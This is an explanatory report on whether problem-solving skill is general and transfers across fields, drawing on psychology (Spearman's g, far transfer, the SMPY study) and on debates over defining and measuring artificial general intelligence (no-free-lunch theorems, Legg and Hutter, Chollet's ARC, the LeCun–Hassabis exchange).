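# Whether Problem-Solving Skill Transfers Across Fields, and What That Means for Artificial General Intelligence

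## What it means for problem-solving skill to be general

Psychologists, historians of science and AI researchers disagree about whether problem-solving skill is general. Some think a person who solves hard problems in one field has an ability that would be useful in almost any other. Others think such a person is a specialist who knows a great deal about one kind of problem and worked on it at a good time. The question of whether a great mathematician who moved to biology would do great biology captures most of the disagreement. The answer matters for schooling, the history of discovery, and the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the intellectual range of a person.

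In *Too Hard For Science?*, a Scientific American series about studies that scientists would love to run but probably can't, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman described an experiment to test whether people who are great in one field could become great in another. Researchers would have to persuade people like Mark Zuckerberg and Lady Gaga to quit their fields and spend ten years trying to become great in a different one, all with equal support. There are too few such people for a decent sample, and the public might not want them to quit. When asked whether Michael Jackson could have created Twitter, Kaufman said probably not, but he wasn't sure.

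Part of the trouble is practical. The rest lies in the question, which runs together four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. *Correlation*: people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.
2. *Transfer*: practice in one field improves performance in another.
3. *Portability*: a person who achieved something exceptional in one field could have done so in another.
4. *Personal origin*: achievement comes from the person rather than from the surroundings.

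Psychologists often call a field of knowledge or a type of task a "domain". Chess, organic chemistry and programming are all domains.

### How the claims come apart

People's scores in different subjects can be closely correlated even if learning one subject doesn't help them learn another. Suppose Ruth needs 500 hours to become competent in each of Latin, chemistry and chess, while Tom needs 1,000 hours for each. If they both study each subject for 500 hours, Ruth will beat Tom on all three tests. In a town full of people like Ruth and Tom, scores in the three subjects would therefore be closely correlated. But Ruth might still need the full 500 hours for chemistry after learning Latin, which would mean that none of her skill in Latin had transferred.

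Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, pooled many earlier studies and found that chess players outscore non-players on mental tests by half a standard deviation, which puts the average player ahead of about seven in ten non-players. Musicians also tend to score well. Yet children who took music lessons scored only 0.03 of a standard deviation higher than children who spent the time on some other activity, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Sala and Gobet conclude that cleverer people are more likely to take up chess and music and to do well at them.

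Ruth would also have made a good chemist had she started with chemistry, so portability can hold even when transfer fails. The question about the mathematician is therefore ambiguous. Someone who had chosen biology at twenty would have brought only a talent for learning, while someone who switches at fifty also brings thirty years of mathematics. Transfer concerns how much those years help in a biology laboratory. In the Scientific American interview, Kaufman raises a related puzzle about why polymaths are scarce. Perhaps a field now takes so long to master that nobody has time for two, or perhaps genius is specific to a domain. Counting polymaths won't show which explanation is right, and only the second would count against portability.

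Correlation between two abilities also doesn't guarantee that exceptional skill in one carries over to the other. If the abilities follow a joint bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, a person's expected distance from average in the second is half their distance in the first, measured in standard deviations. Someone four standard deviations above average in mathematics, about one person in 32,000, will on average be two above in biology, a level that one person in 44 reaches. That person would be a capable biologist, but probably not a Darwin. Only about 1% of such mathematicians would also reach four standard deviations above average in biology, though that is some 300 times the rate among people picked at random.

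Whether achievement originates in the person is a separate question from whether the person's skill is general. Kaufman's list of what greatness requires includes the person's intelligence, personality and interests, but also a nurturing environment and gatekeepers willing to let a newcomer in. Someone whose talents would work in any field might still achieve nothing because they lacked a teacher or a problem that was ready to be solved. Kaufman also mentions Michael Jordan, who did much less well at professional baseball than at basketball, as a hint that even athletic ability is specific. But Jordan switched as an adult after a basketball career, so we can't tell from his case whether he lacked the gift for baseball or only the years of practice.

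The AI researcher François Chollet argues for situational intelligence, the view that what a mind can do depends on its surroundings, tools, culture and history as well as on the mind itself. Crivello quotes his summary of this view in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet sees the brain as one piece of a system that also includes the body, other people and the whole of culture, and he thinks the environment is what currently limits our intelligence. He was arguing against an intelligence explosion, the hypothesised rapid growth of machine intelligence once machines can improve their own design. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, responded from the other side of the debate in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

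The modest part of Chollet's position is hard to deny, but Chollet's further conclusion that there is no such thing as general intelligence needs more argument. Ruth can't learn chemistry without books, but she learns it twice as fast as Tom from the same books.

### Near and far transfer

The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines transfer as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. Near transfer is improvement on tasks very similar to the one practised, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with it on the surface. Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive Training* (2022) gives the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) and to get better at Chinese (far).

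Near and far transfer lie on a continuum of similarity, as Kaminske points out in *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, and cases in the middle are hard to classify. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) distinguishes nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the practised one, and argues that it is therefore misguided to give a single figure for the size of far transfer. Gobet and Sala answer that most cases are easy to classify. An IQ test, for example, is clearly far from a memory drill. That seems right for the studies they have in mind, but less so for a mathematician who joins a group of biologists and finds some of the work familiar and some of it entirely new.

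Skill may also fail to transfer between tasks that look similar. The National Research Council describes an experiment by Ericsson and colleagues (1980) in which a college student practised memorising strings of digits for well over a year. He could remember about seven digits at first and eventually 70 or more. He knew a lot about athletics and had learned to break the strings into running times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he could again remember only about seven, because his method depended on knowledge of running times, which he couldn't apply to letters.

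An older experiment with darts had the opposite result. Two groups of children practised throwing at a target under 12 inches of water, and one group also heard an explanation of how water bends light. The groups did equally well at first. When the experimenters moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation, which applied to both depths, did much better.

### Machines

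In this report, AGI means a system that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Definitions differ, and whether AGI already exists can depend on which one is used. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that Huang gave no definition or test, and that no test is generally accepted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, had made a similar complaint six months earlier.

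Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser also separates generality from level of ability. Those early models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten mental abilities at up to 10% each and gives GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, a total of 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

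*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rival definitions by whether the machine must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: all possible ones, those people can do, or only the important ones. Yann LeCun, a co-author, says that even human intelligence is not general, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagrees. The distinction between doing and learning matters for transfer because a company could build a machine that does a thousand jobs by training it on each one. That machine would have breadth without transfer, and it might fail at a job it hadn't been trained on.

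Most of the evidence about machines concerns language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, the developers' software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Much of this work is specific to one field. The essay *large language models are general but not that general* describes developers cleaning and paraphrasing text to teach a model about one domain, or building many simulated environments so that it can practise tasks such as using a web browser. A model that is skilled in two fields may therefore have been trained separately for each.

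Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores. A model works on these tasks inside a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions, and the harness can make a large difference to the score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark that puts a system into unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goal. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Situational intelligence would lead one to expect this kind of effect, since only the model's surroundings changed.

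### Two pictures of where the ability lies

The four claims reflect two broad views. Both accept that solving problems takes a learner and something to learn from, but they disagree about which of these makes the skill general.

The brain-centred picture locates generality in the learner. MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with the human brain, three pounds of wet grey tissue, and ranks it among the most powerful things in the known universe. Other animals had claws, shells and venom. On this view, the human brain evolved in Africa before anyone had thought of a rocket and later put people on the moon, and a genius is someone with an unusually good one.

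On the culture-centred view, human problem-solving is general because of the knowledge people can learn from others. Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans spread across the globe thanks to "collective brains", groups whose members learn from one another over generations, and that a lone human is close to helpless. An article from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, discusses Henrich's argument alongside the fate of Sir John Franklin, who died with 128 officers and crew after Arctic ice trapped their ships. Franklin and his men were presumably no less clever than the Inuit who lived in the region, but they lacked the local know-how. Similarly, the engineers who led the work on the American moon rocket had already built rockets in wartime Germany, and they drew on knowledge that no one person had worked out. Scholars call such inherited knowledge cumulative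 culture.

Neither picture requires far transfer. An excellent general learner might have to start every subject from nothing, as Ruth does, so a training experiment that finds no far transfer doesn't refute the brain-centred picture. The two pictures differ on portability and personal origin, which are also the hardest claims to test.

### Which evidence can test which claim

The easiest kind of generality to measure is correlation between abilities. Researchers give many people many tests and check whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. Psychologists summarise the overlap as a general factor, or *g*. These scores can't show whether practice in one field produced the skill in another, and they only compare people with each other. As the forum essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues, human abilities could be correlated even if people were bad at most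 of the problems that exist. For example, one person might outperform another on every test, yet both would be very bad at predicting what a complicated computer program chosen at random will do. How wide a range of problems any learner could master is a matter for theoretical argument.

To test transfer, researchers teach one group a skill, give a comparison group something else to do, and test both groups on a task that neither has practised. The same design works on language models, because researchers can vary their training. Testing finished AI systems on seemingly unfamiliar problems gives weaker evidence, because their training may have included similar problems. A high score in one area is also weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against inferring broad capacities from excellent performance on one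 type of task, such as an IQ test.

The history of discovery offers some evidence about how much a discovery depends on the person who makes it. When two people make the same discovery independently, which historians call multiple discovery, neither was indispensable to it. But both may have been extraordinary, so it doesn't follow that just anyone could have made it.

Portability is the claim with the least direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from studies of experts working outside their field and of scientists who change subject, but these people keep their old training and mostly chose the move themselves. Kaufman's more practical proposal in Scientific American would avoid the problem of people choosing their own field. Researchers would recruit willing students who can't decide on a major, measure their general intelligence and particular talents, assign some to subjects that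 suit them and others to subjects at random, and follow them all for at least ten years after they graduate.

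## Theoretical arguments on whether intelligence can be general

Some writers think mathematics has ruled out general intelligence. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about how well a problem-solving method can do on average over every possible problem. The theorem is true, but whether it is relevant to human or machine minds depends on what "every possible problem" includes.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

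Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied the search for the best of a finite number of options. Suppose a prospector wants the richest of 1,000 plots of land but can dig in only ten. A function gives the value of each plot, and the prospector follows an algorithm that uses everything found so far to choose each new plot. Wolpert and Macready averaged each algorithm's results over every possible function, weighting all functions equally, and proved that the average is the same for every algorithm.

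Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the result in symbols. For any two algorithms A and B,

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

Both sums run over every possible function f. Here m is the number of different points the algorithm has tried, Φ is any score based on the values it found there (such as the highest), and E is the expected value of that score.

So a prospector who digs next to the richest plots does no better on average than one who digs next to the poorest plots or at random. In most of the functions in the sum, the values have no pattern, so the prospector can't infer anything about a rich plot's neighbours. The result sounds absurd because real gold lies in seams.

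Wolpert had already proved a companion theorem about learning, where the task is to predict unseen values. In its smallest case, a function f assigns 0 or 1 to each of two points, so there are four possible functions. A learner sees f(1) and has to guess f(2).

| Rule for guessing f(2) | f = 0, 0 | f = 0, 1 | f = 1, 0 | f = 1, 1 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as f(1) | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
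| Opposite of f(1) | wrong | right | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always 0 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
| Always 1 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |

Averaged over all possible functions, every rule for predicting f(2) is right half the time, because whichever value the learner sees, two functions remain possible and they disagree about f(2). More data doesn't help. If f has a thousand points and the learner has seen 999 zeros, two functions are still possible, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, and the average counts them equally.

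Scientists often test rival methods on held-back data and keep the one that predicts best. Wolpert concludes that, averaged over all possible functions, keeping the worst would work just as well.

These results depend on counting all functions equally. Suppose instead that 0, 0 and 1, 1 each occur 40% of the time, and the other two functions each occur 10% of the time. Then the rule "same as f(1)" is right 80% of the time and its opposite 20%. Wolpert shows that, in general, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the probabilities of the problems it is given. He counts all problems equally only as a mathematical tool and doesn't recommend doing so in practice.

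The search theorem holds for some smaller sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if all the functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when shuffling any function's values among its points always produces another function in the set. They think the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition. For example, shuffling the heights on a map of Switzerland doesn't produce a map of another country.

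### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet used the theorem in his 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion, which MIRI's reply quotes at length. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No algorithm beats chance across all possible problems.
2. A general intelligence would have to beat chance across all possible problems.
3. So there is no general intelligence.

Chollet infers that we can only understand an intelligence in relation to a specific problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. He asks whether a newly created human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use the body's eight limbs.

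Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply, rejects the second premise. In our universe, the future resembles the past in ways that a short description can capture. People would fail in a universe without such regularities, but that has no bearing on what they or machines can do in this one. He points out that humans could walk on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to still work there.

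Yudkowsky also needs to show that one learner can be more general than another. He compares four ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

- *A fixed rule* gives heads a probability of 73% on every flip. It is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others.
- *Laplace's rule of succession* gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a few hundred flips it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn that a coin lands heads only 7% of the time.
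- *A person* can also notice order. If the flips run heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads every time, while a person soon predicts each flip with near certainty.
- *Solomonoff induction* considers every pattern that a computer program could generate and gives shorter programs more weight. It would eventually learn any pattern with a short enough program, though no real computer could carry it out.

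Each method can handle a wider range of coins than the one before. Looking for patterns does very little harm if the coin turns out to be fair. "More general" can therefore have a clear meaning even though no method is best at everything.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the habit of ranking all intelligent beings on a single scale. A chess computer and a chimpanzee each succeed at tasks the other fails, so it isn't obvious how to rank them.

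Yudkowsky's reply is incomplete, because a learner's assumptions have to match the particular structure the world has. If the functions 0, 1 and 1, 0 in the table above were more common in nature, the world would be just as structured, but the winning rule would be "opposite of f(1)". Wolpert adds that a good track record can't prove that the assumptions match, because there are as many possible universes in which the record reverses tomorrow as ones in which it continues. This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, which casts doubt on every belief about the future, including the belief that machines will stay narrow. It is therefore no special reason to doubt general intelligence.

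Chollet is right that every learner needs assumptions about the world, so no mind can be a completely blank slate. But these assumptions can be very broad and still work, as Yudkowsky argues. The theorem doesn't establish how broad human assumptions are.

Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) granted that the theorem's assumption that all problems count equally doesn't hold in our universe. He now based his argument that intelligence is specialised on evolution and on what people find hard. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups, so fitness tests would yield a general factor, yet no human body could survive on Venus. He thinks minds are also surprisingly adaptable but suited to only a small part of the range of possible tasks.

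Some of his evidence comes from the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People find nearly optimal routes when there are few points on a flat map. When researchers asked people for the longest route instead, they did worse than a very simple rule of always going to the farthest point. People also pack two-dimensional shapes well, but they do less well in three dimensions and cannot do it in four.

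This is better evidence of specialisation than the theorem, but it concerns people working without tools. A programmer can write software that finds long routes or packs four-dimensional shapes. Chollet acknowledges that tools and cooperation make people more general, but calls the gain incremental. Yudkowsky gives tools more weight: people learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and he expects they could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console. How general humans are therefore depends partly on whether we count their tools, and the brain-centred and culture-centred pictures also disagree about that.

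### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to turn generality into a number. They treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. It takes actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

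- **Υ(π)** is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- **μ** is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense, because a short program can print it. A long random string is complex.
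- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 30.

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. A crude program that only records which actions have worked would score higher.

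Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many of them. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. With unequal weights, gains and losses no longer have to cancel out. An agent that expects simple patterns will sometimes lose, but mostly in environments that have little weight.

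The weighting therefore avoids the theorem by relying on an assumption that the theorem leaves open. Wolpert makes this complaint about attempts to refute him with the same mathematics, which assume that short programs are more likely and then show that some algorithms do better. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's focus on decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

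Legg and Hutter accept that preferring the simplest explanation can mislead. They imagine a man who gives you a $10 note each time you say yes, but will shoot you if you say yes in the 13th round. An intelligent player keeps saying yes and dies, while a less intelligent one may say no in that round and live. Legg and Hutter still want a measure of intelligence that rewards the use of Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster.

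The measure also depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable machine. But even ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths. No general procedure can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The formula clearly defines what it means for one agent to be more general than another, but nobody knows how high a human would score.

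### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The same issues came up in public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast and that Hassabis answered on X that he was "just plain incorrect". LeCun's argument seems to be this:

1. People use "general intelligence" to mean intelligence like that of humans.
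2. Human intelligence is specialised, and only looks general to us.
3. So what people call general intelligence isn't general.

His example is chess. Humans are bad at it, he said, because they can't remember enough positions to search widely through the possible moves. Hassabis replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, but appealed to the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. His argument goes roughly like this:

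1. A system is general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.
2. Human brains are approximate Turing machines, and so could learn anything computable under those conditions.
3. So human brains are general.

Hassabis's argument is too broad because it also applies to a cheap laptop, which is an approximate Turing machine too. With enough memory, the laptop could run any learning program, but without such a program it learns nothing. People are remarkable for how much they learn in one lifetime from limited experience, and a definition of generality that allows unlimited time, memory and data can't capture this.

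LeCun's chess example isn't decisive either. In a paper LeCun co-wrote, Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, isn't good at chess compared with the best computers. But this concerns his level of skill, and someone could be mediocre at a thousand different things and still be general. Hassabis also pointed out that humans invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

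Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument, that people have finite memory, time and attention and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Arithmetic supports the claim about the fraction. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs covers 1,024 cases, so there are 2^1,024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. But nearly all of them have no pattern, and the only way to master one is to memorise more or less the whole list of answers. No mind could learn such a rule from a few examples except by luck, so failing to do so can't be what makes humans specialised. A better test would use problems with a pattern that people can't find, and Chollet's longest-route puzzle is closer to that.

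Much of the dispute is over what "general" means. LeCun and Hassabis both accept that finite minds specialise to some extent, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can quickly learn a wide range of "incredible things". LeCun won't call this ability general because it falls far short of covering everything, while Hassabis will because it is so broad. They could settle this part of the dispute by using two different terms.

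But some questions of fact cannot be answered with the theorem or the Turing machine. One is how quickly people can learn things that evolution never prepared them for. Another is whether one broad system can match a collection of specialists built with the same resources.

### Intelligence as efficiency of learning

Chollet's 2019 proposal drops the idea of a score over all possible environments. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. Each task contributes roughly

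skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages this over the tasks, after weighting each by how much we value it. Skill is the level that the system reaches. Priors are the relevant information it had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the solution the system still has to work out, even given its starting knowledge and the simplest program that succeeds in training. If that program already works on the test, the difficulty is zero and the task doesn't count.

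Under this definition, Ruth scores higher than Tom if she learns chemistry twice as fast, they start with the same knowledge, and hours fairly measure experience. If their starting knowledge is negligible, her score is exactly twice his.

Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can use either to raise a program's skill. They can write the solution into the program by hand, or train it on so many examples that it rarely encounters anything new. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. A human who played that well would have to be a good learner, because people start with no knowledge of the game.

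*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition. His formula has the same practical problem as Legg and Hutter's, since it also depends on the lengths of shortest programs. He therefore built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first of the ARC-AGI series. A test-taker sees about three examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet believes is close to innate, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry.

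Someone has to choose the range of tasks, so we can't use the definition to determine whether human intelligence is general in any absolute sense. Chollet thinks this is appropriate. He chooses tasks that matter to humans and calls universal intelligence an unsound goal.

For simplicity, Chollet's formula also assumes that the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. Ruth would get no credit if learning Latin helped her with chemistry. The basic formula therefore measures a talent for learning but not transfer between tasks, though Chollet says he could extend it to systems that learn throughout their lives.

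### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they refuse to call such a system general and see no reason to use human performance as the standard.

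They reject the existing definitions of AGI because each fails at least one of three requirements:

- *Feasibility*. They say no finite system could be good at everything computable, and fault Legg and Hutter's definition on this ground.
- *Consistency*. A definition that uses the word "general" must mean it. They fault Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult because they don't think human cognition is general.
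- *Assessability*. There must be a clear way to measure progress. OpenAI's standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing set of tests.

The charge against Legg and Hutter is unfair. Their formula scores whatever agents exist and gives the simplest environments the most weight, without requiring any agent to master every environment. The charge of inconsistency is mostly the same dispute over the word "general". Many people would call a machine AGI if it could learn to beat humans at everything they do, whatever its designers called it.

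SAI also falls short of its authors' own requirements. They admit that they haven't defined which tasks are useful. Measuring only speed of learning also invites Chollet's objection that developers can produce skill through extensive training. A system might learn a "new" task in minutes because its developers had already trained it on a thousand similar ones. A fair measure of speed would account for the system's prior knowledge, as Chollet's formula does.

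Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation partly on the no-free-lunch theorem and partly on a separate argument about resources. A system with finite energy has less for each task as it takes on more of them, so a specialist should outperform it. They point to AlphaFold, which its developers designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins, and argue that the AI used for protein folding shouldn't also be the one that folds laundry.

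That reasoning is sound if the tasks have nothing in common, and protein folding and laundry probably share very little. But algebra and physics share a good deal, and if learning one task helps with another, a broad system may do better than a narrow one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Such training can also hurt performance when tasks compete for capacity in the same network, which researchers call negative transfer.

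## Correlations between test scores in people and in language models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists have known this for more than a century, and researchers have recently found the same pattern among language models. They still disagree about its cause.

### Spearman's general factor

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman found positive correlations between children's marks in different school subjects, and between those marks and their scores on simple tests of the senses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no tendency to do so. At one preparatory school, boys' marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with their marks in French and at 0.66 with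 their ability to tell musical notes apart. Spearman proposed that every test measures one ability common to all tests, plus something specific to that test.

Factor analysis makes this idea precise. In the simplest version, a person's score on a test is

score = loading × g + s

Here g is the person's general ability, and s is everything that affects only this test, including luck on the day. The loading is how strongly the test score depends on g. Scores are in standard deviations from the average. Since the s for one test is uncorrelated with the s for another, two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

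Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a shape puzzle 0.6. The predicted correlations are then:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and shapes: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- arithmetic and shapes: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with the observed correlations and looking for loadings that would reproduce them. Here the loading for vocabulary is the square root of 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42, which is 0.8. But a fit with only three tests is weak evidence for Spearman's idea, because most sets of three positive correlations will fit some set of three loadings.

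A fourth test makes the one-factor idea easier to refute, since four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. If a memory test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with shapes. Multiplying the vocabulary–arithmetic correlation by the shapes–memory correlation gives 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168. The other two ways of pairing off the four tests must also give 0.168, or one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations.

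Real scores fit this pattern closely but rarely exactly, because similar tests, such as two vocabulary tests, correlate more than their loadings on g would predict. Psychologists therefore usually describe abilities as a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for. In the example, g accounts for 64% of the variance in vocabulary but only 25% in memory, and about 44% on average across the four tests. That average is realistic, since *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the share of variance that the general factor explains in people at 40 to 50%, and the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. The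 factor also doesn't depend much on who wrote the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which psychologists extracted g from several independently built sets of tests and found that the versions correlated above 0.95.

Human abilities are correlated, but any one person's abilities can still be very uneven. At a correlation of 0.5, about a third of the people who score above average on one test score below average on the other.

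### Predicting performance at work

Psychologists have compared workers' scores on tests of general mental ability with ratings of their job performance to see whether test scores predict more than other test scores. In a widely cited 1998 summary of this research, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51.

That figure includes a correction for range restriction. A firm can only rate the people it hired. If it hired them partly for their test scores, their scores will be more alike than those of the applicants, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it does. For example, if scores and performance correlate at 0.5 among all applicants and the firm hires the top-scoring half, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.33. Researchers try to undo this by scaling the observed correlation back up.

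Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argue that earlier researchers scaled up the correlation between mental ability and job performance too much. In many of the studies, researchers had tested people who already had the job and had mostly been chosen for reasons other than their scores, so selection had barely narrowed the range of scores. With more cautious corrections, the estimate for mental ability falls to 0.31. SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, reports in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* that the best predictor may now be structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Some psychologists object that the lower estimate depends on too many subjective decisions.

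If test scores and job performance both follow bell curves, then of two workers picked at random, the one with the higher test score will do the job better about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51 and about 60% of the time at 0.31. Even the lower correlation is useful to a large employer, but at that level test scores account for only about a tenth of the variance in performance and are a poor guide to whether a particular person will do well in a particular field.

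### People in the top 1%

Most of this research concerns people of ordinary ability, and its findings may not hold for those who make great discoveries. Ordinary tests do little to distinguish among exceptional people, who get nearly every question right. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, mainly to find and develop scientific and technical talent. Its researchers give children of about 12 or 13 the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The SAT is meant for students about four years older, so it is hard enough to separate very able children from extraordinarily able ones.

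*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five groups totaling more than 5,000 participants. The researchers plan to follow them for 50 years, according to *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (Vanderbilt University, 2007).

Park (2007), in *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, followed up 2,409 participants, all of whom had been in the top 1% for their age, more than 25 years after they took the test. Park calculated each person's *level*, the sum of their mathematical and verbal scores, and *tilt*, their mathematical score minus their verbal score.

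Scores predicted how much people went on to achieve, even within this group. The top 1% spans a wide range, starting 2.3 standard deviations above average and including the one person in 10,000 who is at least 3.7 above. Vanderbilt University reports that the participants had together earned 817 patents and published 93 books. Eighteen of them held tenure-track posts in mathematics or science at one of the top 50 American universities. Those 18 had averaged 697 out of 800 on the mathematical part of the exam at age 13, and the lowest score among them was 580, higher than the scores of more than 60% of the older students who normally take it.

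Tilt mattered more for the kind of achievement. People whose mathematical score was much higher than their verbal score tended towards science and technology, while those with the opposite pattern tended towards literature and the humanities. Lubinski and Benbow add that strong spatial ability and an interest in investigating things also distinguish future scientists.

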